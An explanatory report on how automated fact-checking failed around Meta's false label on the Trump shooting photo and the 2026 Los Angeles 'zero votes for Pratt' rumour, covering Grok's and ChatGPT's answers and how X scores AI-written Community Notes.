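One of the two Republican inquiries in Congress came close to asking for such records. On 14 August James Comer, who chaired the House oversight committee, asked Meta for all internal policies and other documents on how it designed, reviewed, managed and updated the chatbot, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *House Oversight Committee investigating Google and Facebook for possible ‘censorship’*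 reported that he set a deadline of 28 August. In his letter to Google, Comer acknowledged that the cause might be a technical error, a safety policy or an intention to mislead.

Senator Eric Schmitt (2024), a Missouri Republican, wrote to both companies on 22 August and cited the photo label as an example of censorship. Only the last of his nine questions dealt with the shooting. In it he asked why the company had "suppressed" information about the shooting, which assumed that it had. He did not ask how the matching system worked, how many posts it had mislabelled, or what Meta had changed to prevent a repeat. Answers to those questions would have shown whether Meta's explanation was true and whether its fix would last.

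### Who made the error

The error was Meta's. Fact-checkers had correctly rated one image, but Meta built the matching system, chose how similar two images had to be to count as a match, and decided to label matches without human review.

The label's wording hid this. It said that fact-checkers had reviewed the photo the user was seeing, but they had reviewed a different one, and software had classified the two as the same. Readers could reasonably conclude that USA Today and AFP had called a famous news photograph a fake. If the label had said that the image resembled one fact-checkers had rated as altered, and had shown the two side by side, it would have been accurate and many users would have spotted the mistake themselves.

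In Meta's defence, checking every match by hand would defeat the purpose of automated matching. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites Meta's reports that about 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union received a fact-checking label during 2025. If one in a thousand of those labels were wrong, there would be about 49,000 false verdicts. But Meta could assign people to check only the matches on posts that are spreading widely, and Vucci's photograph was shared extremely widely. Meta benefits from the scale of automation, and only Meta can set the threshold, count the false matches and correct them.

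### The end of the US programme

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "get rid of fact-checkers" in the United States, saying that they had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Sanders (2025) pointed out in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact* that he offered no examples or data. Sanders edits PolitiFact, which took part in Meta's fact-checking programme and so had an interest in keeping it. Still, the photo label is a bad example of fact-checker bias, since Meta itself had traced that error to its software.

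Meta's US fact-checking programme ended on 7 April 2025, the date given in FOX LA's *Meta to stop fact-checking in the US on April 7*. Kaplan, by then Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers", according to The Hill's *Meta fact-checking program to officially end Monday*. Community Notes replaced the fact checks. Unlike a "false" rating, a note does not reduce a post's reach.

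When Meta ended the programme in the United States, it removed this source of error there but also lost the benefit of matching. Mündges explains that users must now write and approve a new note from scratch for each copy of a post. After about a year and a half, Meta had published just over 50,000 notes, in a smaller market than the European Union.

Meta says it now labels twice as many US posts a day as under the old programme. That is hard to reconcile with the European figures, and Mündges knows of no published data on the old US programme that would resolve the question. The notes also seem to cover different claims from those that fact-checkers cover. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. One of the posts without a note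 made a false claim about voter fraud in New York City's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

Democrats in Congress are now pressing Meta as well. On 17 August 2026, nineteen House Democrats wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta's safeguards for the midterms were inadequate (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). They asked, among other things, how much misinformation the notes had flagged compared with the fact-checkers, and requested a reply by 18 September.

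Meta still uses professional fact-checkers outside the United States, so a label meant for a fake could still spread to the original there. On 9 September 2026 Meta announced a test of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat the notes as a direct replacement, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Meta has given no date for replacing the fact-checkers.

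## The Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026

People on X claimed that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026. The correct information was public from the start, but AI systems gave answers that supported the rumour, and people kept citing AI as evidence after officials had refuted the claim. Fact-checkers had likewise already published the right answer when Meta's software put a false label on the real photograph of Trump.

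Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star, ran against Mayor Karen Bass and City Councilmember Nithya Raman, both Democrats. The primary is nonpartisan, and the top two candidates go on to a November runoff unless one wins more than half the vote. Pratt was in second place on election night and finished third.

### One minute on election night

Dean Logan, who runs elections for Los Angeles County, gave the timetable for election night in a report to the county's supervisors, *Election Status Update* (Logan, 2026). His office released its first results, from mail ballots, before 8:15 p.m. It then added the ballots cast in person before election day.

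News sites got these figures through the Associated Press (AP), whose software collects totals from the county's website. At about 8:35 p.m. the AP feed picked up new votes for Bass, Raman and some minor candidates, but none for Pratt and eight others. The next update added the missing votes. The Los Angeles Times reported that it found both updates in data its own site had pulled that night. The Miami Herald reprinted the report as *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026). AP said the updates were exactly one minute apart, while Justin Grimmer, a Stanford political scientist who downloaded the feed, said they were 41 seconds apart.

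McCullough's PolitiFact fact-check, *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (2026), gives the vote totals before and after, and the totals in the screenshots people shared.

| Candidate | First results | Votes added | Correct new total | Total in the screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass | 117,579 | 12,850 | 130,429 | 130,429 |
| Pratt | 86,323 | 21,870 | 108,193 | 86,323 |
| Raman | 61,949 | 9,521 | 71,470 | 71,470 |

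The county had added 48,433 votes for all candidates. The first AP update contained 24,834 of them, the source of the "24,000" figure. The other 23,599 arrived a minute later, and more than nine in ten were for Pratt. He won about 45% of the whole release, so people spreading the rumour were citing a good result for him as proof that he was being cheated.

The update happened on 2 June. McCullough and the Los Angeles Times both place it on election night, and the totals in the screenshots follow directly from the first results. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, puts it on the night of 3 June, but Logan's schedule lists the county's update that day for between 4 and 5 p.m., so there was no evening release for the feed to split.

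### How the rumour spread

People took screenshots straight away, but the rumour reached its largest audience two days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The AP feed briefly shows no new votes for Pratt |
| 4 June | A post on X says "0/24,000" and calls the result impossible; Elon Musk writes that "they" are no longer trying to hide the fraud |
| 5 June | Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, repeats the claim; AP and the county explain the error; late that night the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles calls the claim false |
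| 7 June | Raman overtakes Pratt |
| 8 June | AP projects that Raman will reach the runoff; Trump calls the election rigged |
| 26 June | The county certifies the result |
| 5 November | Bass concedes the runoff to Raman |

*Ballot Drop Did NOT Give Spencer Pratt ZERO Out Of 24,000 Votes* (Duke, 2026) quotes the 4 June post as saying that a man with "around 30% support" had received no votes in a ballot drop, and that "Doors need to be kicked in". DiResta, who studies online rumours, found 29 posts on X making the claim, with about 25 million views in total.

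The prosecutor, Bill Essayli, is a Trump appointee with no obvious reason to protect Democrats. He wrote that his office had reviewed the county's records and that "Each candidate received votes in every update." But *DOJ debunks social media claim of discrepancy in LA mayor vote count* (Iyer, 2026, for CNN) reports that earlier that day he had said there was evidence of election fraud in California. Anyone who wanted to keep believing in fraud could quote the earlier statement and leave out the denial.

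Pratt's lead over Raman shrank because California counts mail ballots that arrive up to a week after election day if voters posted them in time, and those ballots lean Democratic. He led by about 40,000 votes on the morning after the primary, 20,672 on Friday evening and 7,494 on Saturday, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt questions how votes get counted in California* (2026) and DiResta's *Red Mirage, Blue Shift, Online Cope* (2026). The district figures in Los Angeles County's *Final Official Statement of Votes Cast* (2026) add up to 292,593 votes for Bass, 247,781 for Raman and 217,977 for Pratt. Pratt got about 37% of the ballots cast in person and 22% of those cast by mail.

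The disputed update could not have changed the outcome, even if the rumour had been true and all 24,834 votes in it were invented. Without the 9,521 of those votes that went to Raman, she would still have led Pratt by more than 20,000.

### What the AI systems told people

According to DiResta's article on the notes, Grok at first described the result as anomalous but added that the data "might be incomplete". Both points were correct, and the incomplete data fully explained the anomaly. But Grok could not tell readers which point mattered more, and an answer that leads with "anomalous" will sound like support to someone who already suspects fraud. Once corrections had appeared online, Grok began answering that the claim was false. DiResta does not say how long that took or how many people had read the earlier answers.

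Some people reported Grok's answer as much firmer than this. A proposed Community Note on one of the posts said, "Grok says the post is correct." The note's writer may have exaggerated, or Grok may have given that user a different answer, as it gave conflicting answers about the airport video in 2025.

X has its own AI tool for drafting corrections, called Collaborative Notes, which lets experienced contributors edit the drafts. For a post with 2.9 million views, the tool drafted a note saying that the results showed a batch in which Pratt gained no votes while others did, and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. The tool had checked whether the screenshot was real, and it was, since news sites had briefly displayed those numbers. But the post was about what the county had counted, so a reader who saw the draft would have taken it as confirmation that a batch of ballots contained no votes for Pratt.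 The tool later updated the note with accurate information, and X displayed neither version.

Writing about Raman's comeback, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck said ChatGPT "can't find a single example" in American history of a third-place candidate overtaking the second-place candidate days after an election. He concluded that Los Angeles has "3rd world country elections", according to the Washington Examiner's *Voter fraud or a ‘red mirage’?* (2026).

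ChatGPT's failure to find such cases is weak evidence that none exist, because it would probably have failed either way. Most records of past elections give the final result but not who was third on the Thursday after the vote. The question also excludes most elections, since third place only matters when two candidates advance, and few states count as slowly as California. *Election fraud claims in California* (Saul, 2026) gives some precedents. The closest is a 2024 California primary in which Evan Low and Joe Simitian were effectively tied for second place before late ballots put Low through. Another is a 2018 congressional race in which late mail ballots erased the lead of the Republican David Valadao, but only two candidates were running, so it doesn't answer Starbuck's exact point.

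The sequence may have been rare, as Starbuck said, but that alone does not show fraud. The last major poll before the primary had Raman at 25% and Pratt at 22%, so her finish ahead of him matched that poll. Los Angeles saw a similar shift in 2022, when Bass trailed Rick Caruso by about 12,000 votes early in the count and went on to win by about nine points.

On 8 June the columnist Kelly Sadler repeated both claims in the Washington Times, writing that ChatGPT had found no precedent and that Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. She added an estimate from SuperGrok, the paid version of Grok, that the odds were "less than 1 in trillions". Saul points out that Sadler also quoted Essayli's complaints about California's elections but did not mention that he had denied the rumour three days earlier.

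### How a rumour becomes evidence for itself

Grok's training data could not contain a vote count from two days earlier, so its answer depended on what it found online. DiResta explains that a search in the first hours of a rumour often returns the rumour itself.

The number made this worse. The county had released 48,433 votes, and the figure of 24,000 existed only because the AP feed had split that release in two. A search for "Pratt", "0" and "24,000" would therefore match the posts making the accusation much better than the county's results page, which was the best evidence against the claim but did not contain that figure. News articles that repeated the number while refuting the claim solved this problem, but the Los Angeles Times did not publish its explanation until 5 June.

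The number of matching posts can also mislead. Suppose one independent witness to a strange vote total would double the odds that it was real. Twenty independent witnesses would double the odds twenty times, multiplying them by about a million. But twenty posts of the same screenshot come from one witness, so together they should double the odds only once. A system that treats each copy as a separate source will become very confident without good reason.

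AI answers can then become sources themselves. A note writer cited Grok, and Sadler's newspaper column included SuperGrok's estimate, which a later search could find under the newspaper's name. If Grok retrieved the column, it might treat its own operator's earlier output as independent reporting.

Grok did not necessarily have to wait for journalists, because an AI agent could check the claim the way Grimmer did. He told the Los Angeles Times that he opened the source code of a results page, found the feed, downloaded it and read the updates. But Grok usually replies in about a minute. An operator would have to let it take longer to make checks of this kind, or have it say that it has only read what people are posting.

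### What zero out of 24,000 can prove

The people who called the result impossible had a point. If each ballot in a random batch has a 30% chance of being for Pratt, it has a 70% chance of being for someone else. The probability that all 24,000 are for someone else is 0.7 multiplied by itself 24,000 times:

0.7^24,000 ≈ 10^-3,718

That is a decimal point followed by 3,717 zeros before the first other digit. SuperGrok's "less than 1 in trillions" was a huge understatement.

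The batch was not random. The Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Reporting Election Results* (2026) had announced before the election that the second release would consist of early in-person ballots. Even so, no ordinary batch of real ballots would explain a zero for Pratt. He got about 12% among mail voters in the city's part of the 43rd congressional district, one of his weakest areas. The probability that a batch of 24,000 ballots with that level of support would contain no votes for him is below 10^-1,300.

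So something other than chance produced the zero, but it was a mistake to assume that it must have been fraud. The update would show zero if someone had removed Pratt's votes, but also if the feed had not yet collected them. The tiny probability is evidence against a third explanation, that the feed had shown a complete batch of genuine ballots, which nobody involved needed to defend.

Bayes' rule shows what evidence could separate fraud from a lag. In its odds form, it says:

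odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if fraud ÷ chance of the evidence if lag)

A very suspicious person might start out believing that fraud is ten times as likely as a lag. The chances in this table are invented, but they err in favor of the fraud theory.

| Evidence | Chance if fraud | Chance if lag | Odds of fraud to lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 10 to 1 |
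| One update shows no new votes for Pratt | 1 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| The next update adds votes for Pratt and none for Bass or Raman | 0.01 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| County records give Pratt votes in that release | 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 20 |
| Outsiders' logs match the county's records | 0.1 | 1 | 1 to 200 |

The update with no votes for Pratt doesn't make either a lag or theft more likely. The next update is the strongest evidence, because a lag requires the missing votes to appear soon afterwards, while a thief would have no reason to put them back and then give Bass and Raman nothing. County records are weaker evidence, since dishonest officials might falsify them. But McCullough also checked the Ballot Book (an independent election data service) and a project that copies each update from the county's website. Neither had a batch without votes for Pratt.

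Even someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of fraud would end at 1 to 2, and should think a lag more likely. They could keep their original odds only if they believed that fraud would have produced all of this evidence too, which means that the county, AP and the outsiders were all involved. DiResta thinks some of the rumour's audience already believed this, and took each new source that agreed with the county as a sign of a bigger plot.

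Ten to one was also a strange starting point. Duke recalls a glitch in AP's data in November 2020 that seemed to move thousands of votes from Trump to Biden but never appeared in the official counts. Feeds that collect figures automatically from thousands of counties are bound to go wrong occasionally. Eight minor candidates also received no votes in the update, which was another clue because nobody has suggested a plot against them.

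This calculation covers only one batch, so it cannot rule out fraud elsewhere in the election, and Essayli's office was pursuing other allegations. It does show what a chatbot would have needed to look for to give a useful answer. If a chatbot only calculates the odds of a zero among random ballots, its user is likely to mistake the result for an answer about fraud.

### Who caused the error and who corrected it

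The county published correct totals throughout. Its spokesman, Michael Sanchez, told the Los Angeles Times that Pratt had received votes "in every single result update", and the office answered other reporters and posted photographs and videos of the count. It had also told the public in advance what each release would contain. Logan's office could have helped a little more by keeping a searchable log of every release so that a person or chatbot looking up the rumour could find the correct figures and their release times.

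AP supplied the misleading update, corrected the numbers within about a minute without being asked, and later explained the order in which the votes had arrived. It did not explain why its software had collected the candidates in two groups, or say that it would prevent a repeat. It could, for example, hold back an update until the software has collected new figures for every candidate. Grimmer criticises news organisations for thinking about speed and not adjusting to an audience that reads their feeds as official government reports. That seems fair, though AP played no part in the claim that its lag was a crime. The Los Angeles Times, which had displayed the incomplete figures, investigated its own data and published a clear account three days later.

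xAI and OpenAI are responsible for how their products answered. Grok's later replies were accurate, but they would only have reached people who asked again or returned to the thread, and DiResta reports no effort by xAI to correct the earlier ones. ChatGPT's answer is harder to judge. Starbuck shared its conclusion without the question he had asked, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT warned him that its search was a poor test.

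X is responsible for the Collaborative Note and for the lack of any correction under the posts. The platform gave someone scrolling past "0/24,000" no sign that the claim was false, although people had written dozens of accurate notes about it.

Musk, who owns X and xAI, helped spread the rumour. In 2025, when he disliked an answer from Grok, he promised to fix it by morning, so he knew how to get a correction made quickly. Instead, after Raman overtook Pratt and days after Essayli's denial, he shared posts that called her gains a "statistical impossibility", according to The American Bazaar (2026). Neither McCullough nor DiResta mentions a retraction from Musk or Luna.

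The people who made the accusation are mainly responsible for it. The update that explained the screenshot of the news site was already public when the famous post appeared on 4 June. Starbuck and Sadler also chose to present a chatbot's answers as evidence. Sadler had the weakest excuse, because by 8 June the explanation had been easy to find for three days.

The only penalties came from two betting companies, Kalshi and Polymarket. Both had been paying influencers to share their odds on X, and some of those influencers used Pratt's falling odds to claim that the count was crooked. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Kalshi told influencers to delete such posts after NPR asked about them. Kalshi also banned its paid promoters from questioning the integrity of an election. Polymarket withdrew its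 sponsorship label from posts by two creators but did not ask them to delete anything.

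## Machine-written Community Notes and the rule that decides which ones appear

Contributors wrote dozens of accurate Community Notes about the Spencer Pratt rumour, but X displayed none of them, mainly because its rule for choosing notes depends on agreement between people who usually disagree. AI systems have been writing notes under the same rule since 2025, and by June 2026 they were writing more than half of the notes that appeared on X.

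### From a request to a displayed note

When Community Notes began in January 2021, volunteers wrote and rated every note. In July 2025 X announced that developers could build bots to write notes too, though the bots "must earn the ability to write notes", as quoted in BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. The first bot joined on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the process from the inside, since they are the engineers who run it:

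1. Users signal that a post may be misleading, by requesting a note or by asking "@grok is this true?" underneath it. X collects such posts into feeds for the bots.
2. A bot picks a post, looks for evidence and drafts a short note with a link to a source.
3. The bot submits the note, if it has not used up its quota for the day.
4. Volunteers rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. They can see that an AI wrote it.
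5. An algorithm scores the ratings. If the score is high enough, X displays the note to everyone under the post. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to get this far.

A new bot has to pass a test on its 50 most recent notes before volunteers see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must get past a classifier that detects harassment and abuse. Another model predicts, from past ratings, whether people will think the notes address the claim without adding opinion. None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. A link passes if it works, even if the page has nothing to do with the claim, which was the problem with the draft note about the Boston Common footage. Some developers add a stricter check themselves. *World's First AI Community Note* (Nathan Young, 2025) describes a bot that opens the linked page and confirms that the text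 supports the note.

After the test, a bot's daily limit depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they rejected, divided by the total it wrote. A bot with 15 helpful notes and 5 rejected ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it may submit 500. If raters rejected eight of the last ten of its notes they decided on, the limit falls to two a day. By the end of June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test, 32 had published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

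### How X scores a note

X treats a Helpful rating as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It then tries to predict every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

Each predicted rating starts from the overall mean. The rater intercept is higher for people who rate all notes generously. The rater's and note's factors represent taste, and the prediction rises when they have the same sign. The note intercept captures the support that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025), written by members of X's team and outside academics, explains that a note needs very broad appeal to get a high score.

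The software calculates the factors from who has agreed with whom on past notes, without any data on which party a rater supports. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the factors still closely follow politics, with negative values for people who rate like the left and positive values for people who rate like the right.

X's published guide has put the basic threshold for display at an intercept of 0.40, but a note that clears it may still not appear. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from R Street, a think tank that opposes most regulation of platforms, describes an extra filter that holds back a note when its early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most raters liked it.

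Suppose ten people rate two notes. Eight lean left and have a factor of −1, and two lean right and have a factor of +1. The overall mean is 0.2, and every rater intercept is 0.

| | Note backed by one side | Note backed moderately by both |
|---|---|---|
| Eight left-leaning raters | All choose Helpful (average 1.0) | Four Helpful, four Somewhat Helpful (average 0.75) |
| Two right-leaning raters | Both choose Not Helpful (average 0) | One Helpful, one Somewhat Helpful (average 0.75) |
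| Average of all ten ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Displayed at a threshold of 0.40? | No | Yes |

The values for the one-sided note reproduce its ratings exactly. For a left-leaning rater, the formula gives 0.2 + 0 + 0.30 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1.0, and for a right-leaning rater, it gives 0.2 + 0 + 0.30 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. This note would win a simple vote, with eight Helpful ratings against five and a higher average. It loses here because the formula attributes much of its support to its appeal to left-leaning raters.

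Adding another hundred left-leaning raters who all chose Helpful would leave the intercept at 0.30. But if one of the right-leaning raters had chosen Somewhat Helpful, the intercept would be about 0.43 and the note would clear the threshold.

X's actual calculation estimates everyone's factors from millions of ratings and pulls every note's intercept towards zero. Li and Bakker point out that this pull matters most for notes with few ratings, so a good note that few people have seen will tend to score too low.

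The note's accuracy affects its score only if raters on both sides recognise and reward it, because the formula has no term for whether the note is true.

### Sixty notes about Spencer Pratt

Notes on many rumours reach Helpful status, but none of those on the Los Angeles rumour did. DiResta used X's public data to see what had happened to every note about it. On 10 June 2026 she found 60 notes on the 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one refuted it, most citing the county's results page or independent records of the count, and AI bots had written 13 of the notes. Eight notes argued that the false claim was true.

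X labels undecided notes "Needs More Ratings", and often they do need more. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes across X had fewer than ten ratings in June 2026. But the notes about Pratt had plenty. NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from notes on which raters disagree, put nearly all of them in the category "No Consensus".

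DiResta concludes that on a claim one political faction badly wants to believe, the rule can let that faction veto a basic fact. The formula works this way for the one-sided note in the example. She does not report how left-leaning and right-leaning raters voted on these notes, so the veto is an inference from the deadlock, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. People who distrusted the county could still decline to click Helpful, even though its records could settle whether Pratt got votes in that release.

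The same rule also kept the eight false notes off the site. Most people who rate a note came across the post themselves, and the audience for these posts probably included many who thought the election was rigged. So under a simple majority vote, X might have displayed a note endorsing the fraud claims.

The Pratt posts were not unusual in going uncorrected. NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false midterm posts it sampled, including any for which nobody had written one. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a similar figure for posts with at least one proposed note, 91% of which never display any. The notes that do appear have historically arrived after about 80% of the likes, replies and reposts. A correction that takes most of a day might still be useful for a health myth that circulates for years, but it would often come too late for a rumour about a vote count that changes every evening.

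### Do AI systems write better notes?

The best evidence comes from Li and Bakker, who built a bot and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was warranted and, if so, wrote it. The bot skipped 29.0% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people who rated notes as usual and had not signed up for a study.

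X displayed 13.07% of the bot's notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but the bot was at a disadvantage. X gave bots a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote their notes first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and notes with few ratings get lower scores.

Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings and found that politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. They then recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. More of the AI notes would also have qualified for display, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

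Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups by politics. The AI notes had an advantage of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. This is discouraging for rumours like the one about Pratt, because most people who believed it were on the right. More neutral wording and better sources seem to win over people in the middle, but a deadlocked note needs support from the side that is rejecting it. However, the experiment covered posts on all subjects, and election claims could show a different pattern.

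R Street is more optimistic. It examined all 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, and found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Displayed, political notes only | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Ratings used for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a decision | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

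R Street concludes that AI can get more corrections onto divisive posts. But most of the gap it found between bots and people on political notes probably comes from the choice of posts, since Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts and found a much smaller advantage for bots. In R Street's comparison, bots worked from feeds of posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post. Bots could also only argue that a post was misleading, while more than a sixth of the human notes argued that a post was fine.

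R Street also reports that 88.8% of AI notes "succeeded", compared with 68.5% of human notes. These figures count only notes that reached a final verdict. They leave out notes that the polarisation filter blocked, which are the kind a disputed election is likely to produce. R Street says that the most socially valuable corrections, on wars and political claims, are the least likely to reach users.

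Both studies found that raters often thought the AI notes were unnecessary, usually because the bot had taken a joke or an opinion literally. In Li and Bakker's comparison, critics of a note called it unnecessary 36.6% of the time for AI notes and 25.7% for human ones. During an election, when people post a lot of sarcasm about their opponents, a bot like this could take up much of volunteers' time.

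Both studies measured what raters thought of the notes, which is what X's rule rewards, but neither checked whether the notes were true. Raters do catch some errors. Columbia Journalism Review found one bot that wrote that an incident in September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency had "ended in January 2021", and another that called the sitting president a "private citizen". Raters kept both notes off the site, but almost any American would spot those mistakes. A wrong deadline for returning mail ballots in one county would be much harder to catch.

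People also sometimes use AI in the notes they write. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes cited a Grok answer as a source, a higher share than cited Reuters.

A bot that checks election rumours may be unable to read the official sources it needs. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes this problem with her own bot, which drafts corrections for her to approve. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, as do social networks where officials often post their explanations. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information somewhere it can read. Election offices that want AI systems to get their rules right should make sure those systems can access the pages that explain them.

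### X's own bots

In May 2026 most of the AI writers seemed to be outsiders. Indicator reported in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of that month. It described them as anonymous bots and said power over fact-checking was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, the X vice president in charge of the programme, replied that people clearly valued the notes.

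That autumn, Miller and colleagues described a system called the Community Writer. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an article with two Indicator journalists, reported that the system runs six accounts, that X operates them, and that they wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September. Before then, it had not been clear that X was behind most of the published notes.

| Period | Who wrote the notes | Share of displayed notes | Source |
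|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street |
| 1–21 May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's six accounts | 55% | DiResta |

Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer gets no special treatment. It uses the same public interface as other bots, faces the same test and quotas, and needs the same approval from volunteers. X has also published its code. DiResta and colleagues accept that the human raters are still a real filter, but point out that outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to posts, while X's engineers get both for free. In June the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts to get about 3,600 notes displayed, and few volunteers could afford to produce that many. Its notes are not noticeably better than those of the other leading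 bots. About 9% of the Community Writer's notes reach Helpful status when deleted notes are included.

The Community Writer raises a more specific concern for elections because it is designed to predict, at each stage, what raters will accept. One model estimates whether a post is likely to end up with a displayed note, and in the largest feed it discards about 83% of posts. Two versions of Grok write the drafts, one of them trained on notes that people had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes any note that seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

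This is a sensible way to save volunteers' time. On most subjects, learning what raters accept is probably a decent substitute for learning what is accurate. But if raters keep deadlocking over accurate notes about election fraud, the software will learn that notes on such posts rarely succeed, and it may skip those posts or withdraw a correct note after a few hostile ratings. Miller and colleagues do not report how many accurate election notes the software withdrew or never wrote, and X should publish that figure before the next disputed count.

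X's dominance also makes its two fact-checking products less independent of each other. Grok already relies on Community Notes, as it did with the fake airport video, and it may now have drafted the note it relies on. If Grok misreads a claim, its reply in the thread and the proposed note under the post could contain the same error, and only the volunteers could keep that error from reaching a wider audience.

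### Reasons to keep the rule

ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that users across the political spectrum, including some who had been corrected, trust the notes that appear. ISD attributes this trust to the collaborative design and to the explanation in each note, which many users find more persuasive than a fact-checker's verdict. Professional fact-checkers have struggled to win this kind of trust from the right.

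Notes also slow the spread of false posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another that put the average reduction in spread at 62%. They also cite a check of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that judged 97% of them entirely accurate. That figure may not carry over to elections, because vaccine claims can be checked against well-established medical sources and a new vote count has no comparable sources. Because few posts get a note, the overall effect can still be small. *Needs More Ratings* refers to research that found only limited reductions in engagement with misinformation across the platform.

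AI has increased the supply of Community Notes. The number displayed each day rose by 86% between the launch of the bots and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI, and might otherwise have had no correction.

X also releases the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. DiResta was able to count the stalled notes about Pratt because of this release, which also made the studies by R Street and by Li and Bakker possible. No comparable release exists for Grok's replies, ChatGPT's answers or Meta's old matching system.

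Displaying accurate notes whether or not people agree on them would fix the Los Angeles failure, but someone would have to decide which notes are accurate. If X decided, the company would be judging claims about an election in which its owner was promoting one side's rumour. If professional fact-checkers decided, the people who distrusted the count would probably distrust them too. Agreement is a poor test of truth, but it is difficult for any one party to control, which is useful in a contested election.

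### Who answers for a wrong note, or a missing one

The developer of a bot is responsible for what it drafts, and some developers take this seriously. DiResta approves each of her bot's notes before it goes out. Alex Mahadevan, who describes his bot for politics and elections in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, publishes every step it takes. X requires nothing like this. A bot needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number, but its developer can stay anonymous to the public, and R Street could not identify who ran most of the accounts it studied. A bot whose notes do badly with raters gets a smaller quota and can lose access to the larger feeds of posts. But both penalties depend on ratings, so a false note that both sides liked would count in the bot's favour.

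Raters decide whether a note appears, but holding any one of them responsible would make little sense. They are unpaid, X gives them pseudonyms in its data, and each casts one rating among dozens. The case is different when someone organises the voting. In another article, Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had reached Helpful status in about three hours and lost it roughly a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other. They could not prove that the appeal caused the note to lose its status, but X has the voting records and could investigate.

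X has by far the most control. It sets the threshold, chooses the filters, decides which posts go to the bots, and displays the result. Miller and colleagues stress the principle that users, "not the platform or an AI", control which notes appear. That was a fair description when volunteers wrote nearly all the notes, but it is less convincing now that X's own software drafts most of the displayed notes and selects which of its drafts reach the volunteers. X is the developer, operator and platform for any false note from the Community Writer.

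X's new role may also weaken its legal protection. In June 2026, before that role was clear, R Street argued that Community Notes depends on Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for content provided by someone else, such as a user. A note written by X's own AI is much harder to describe as someone else's content.

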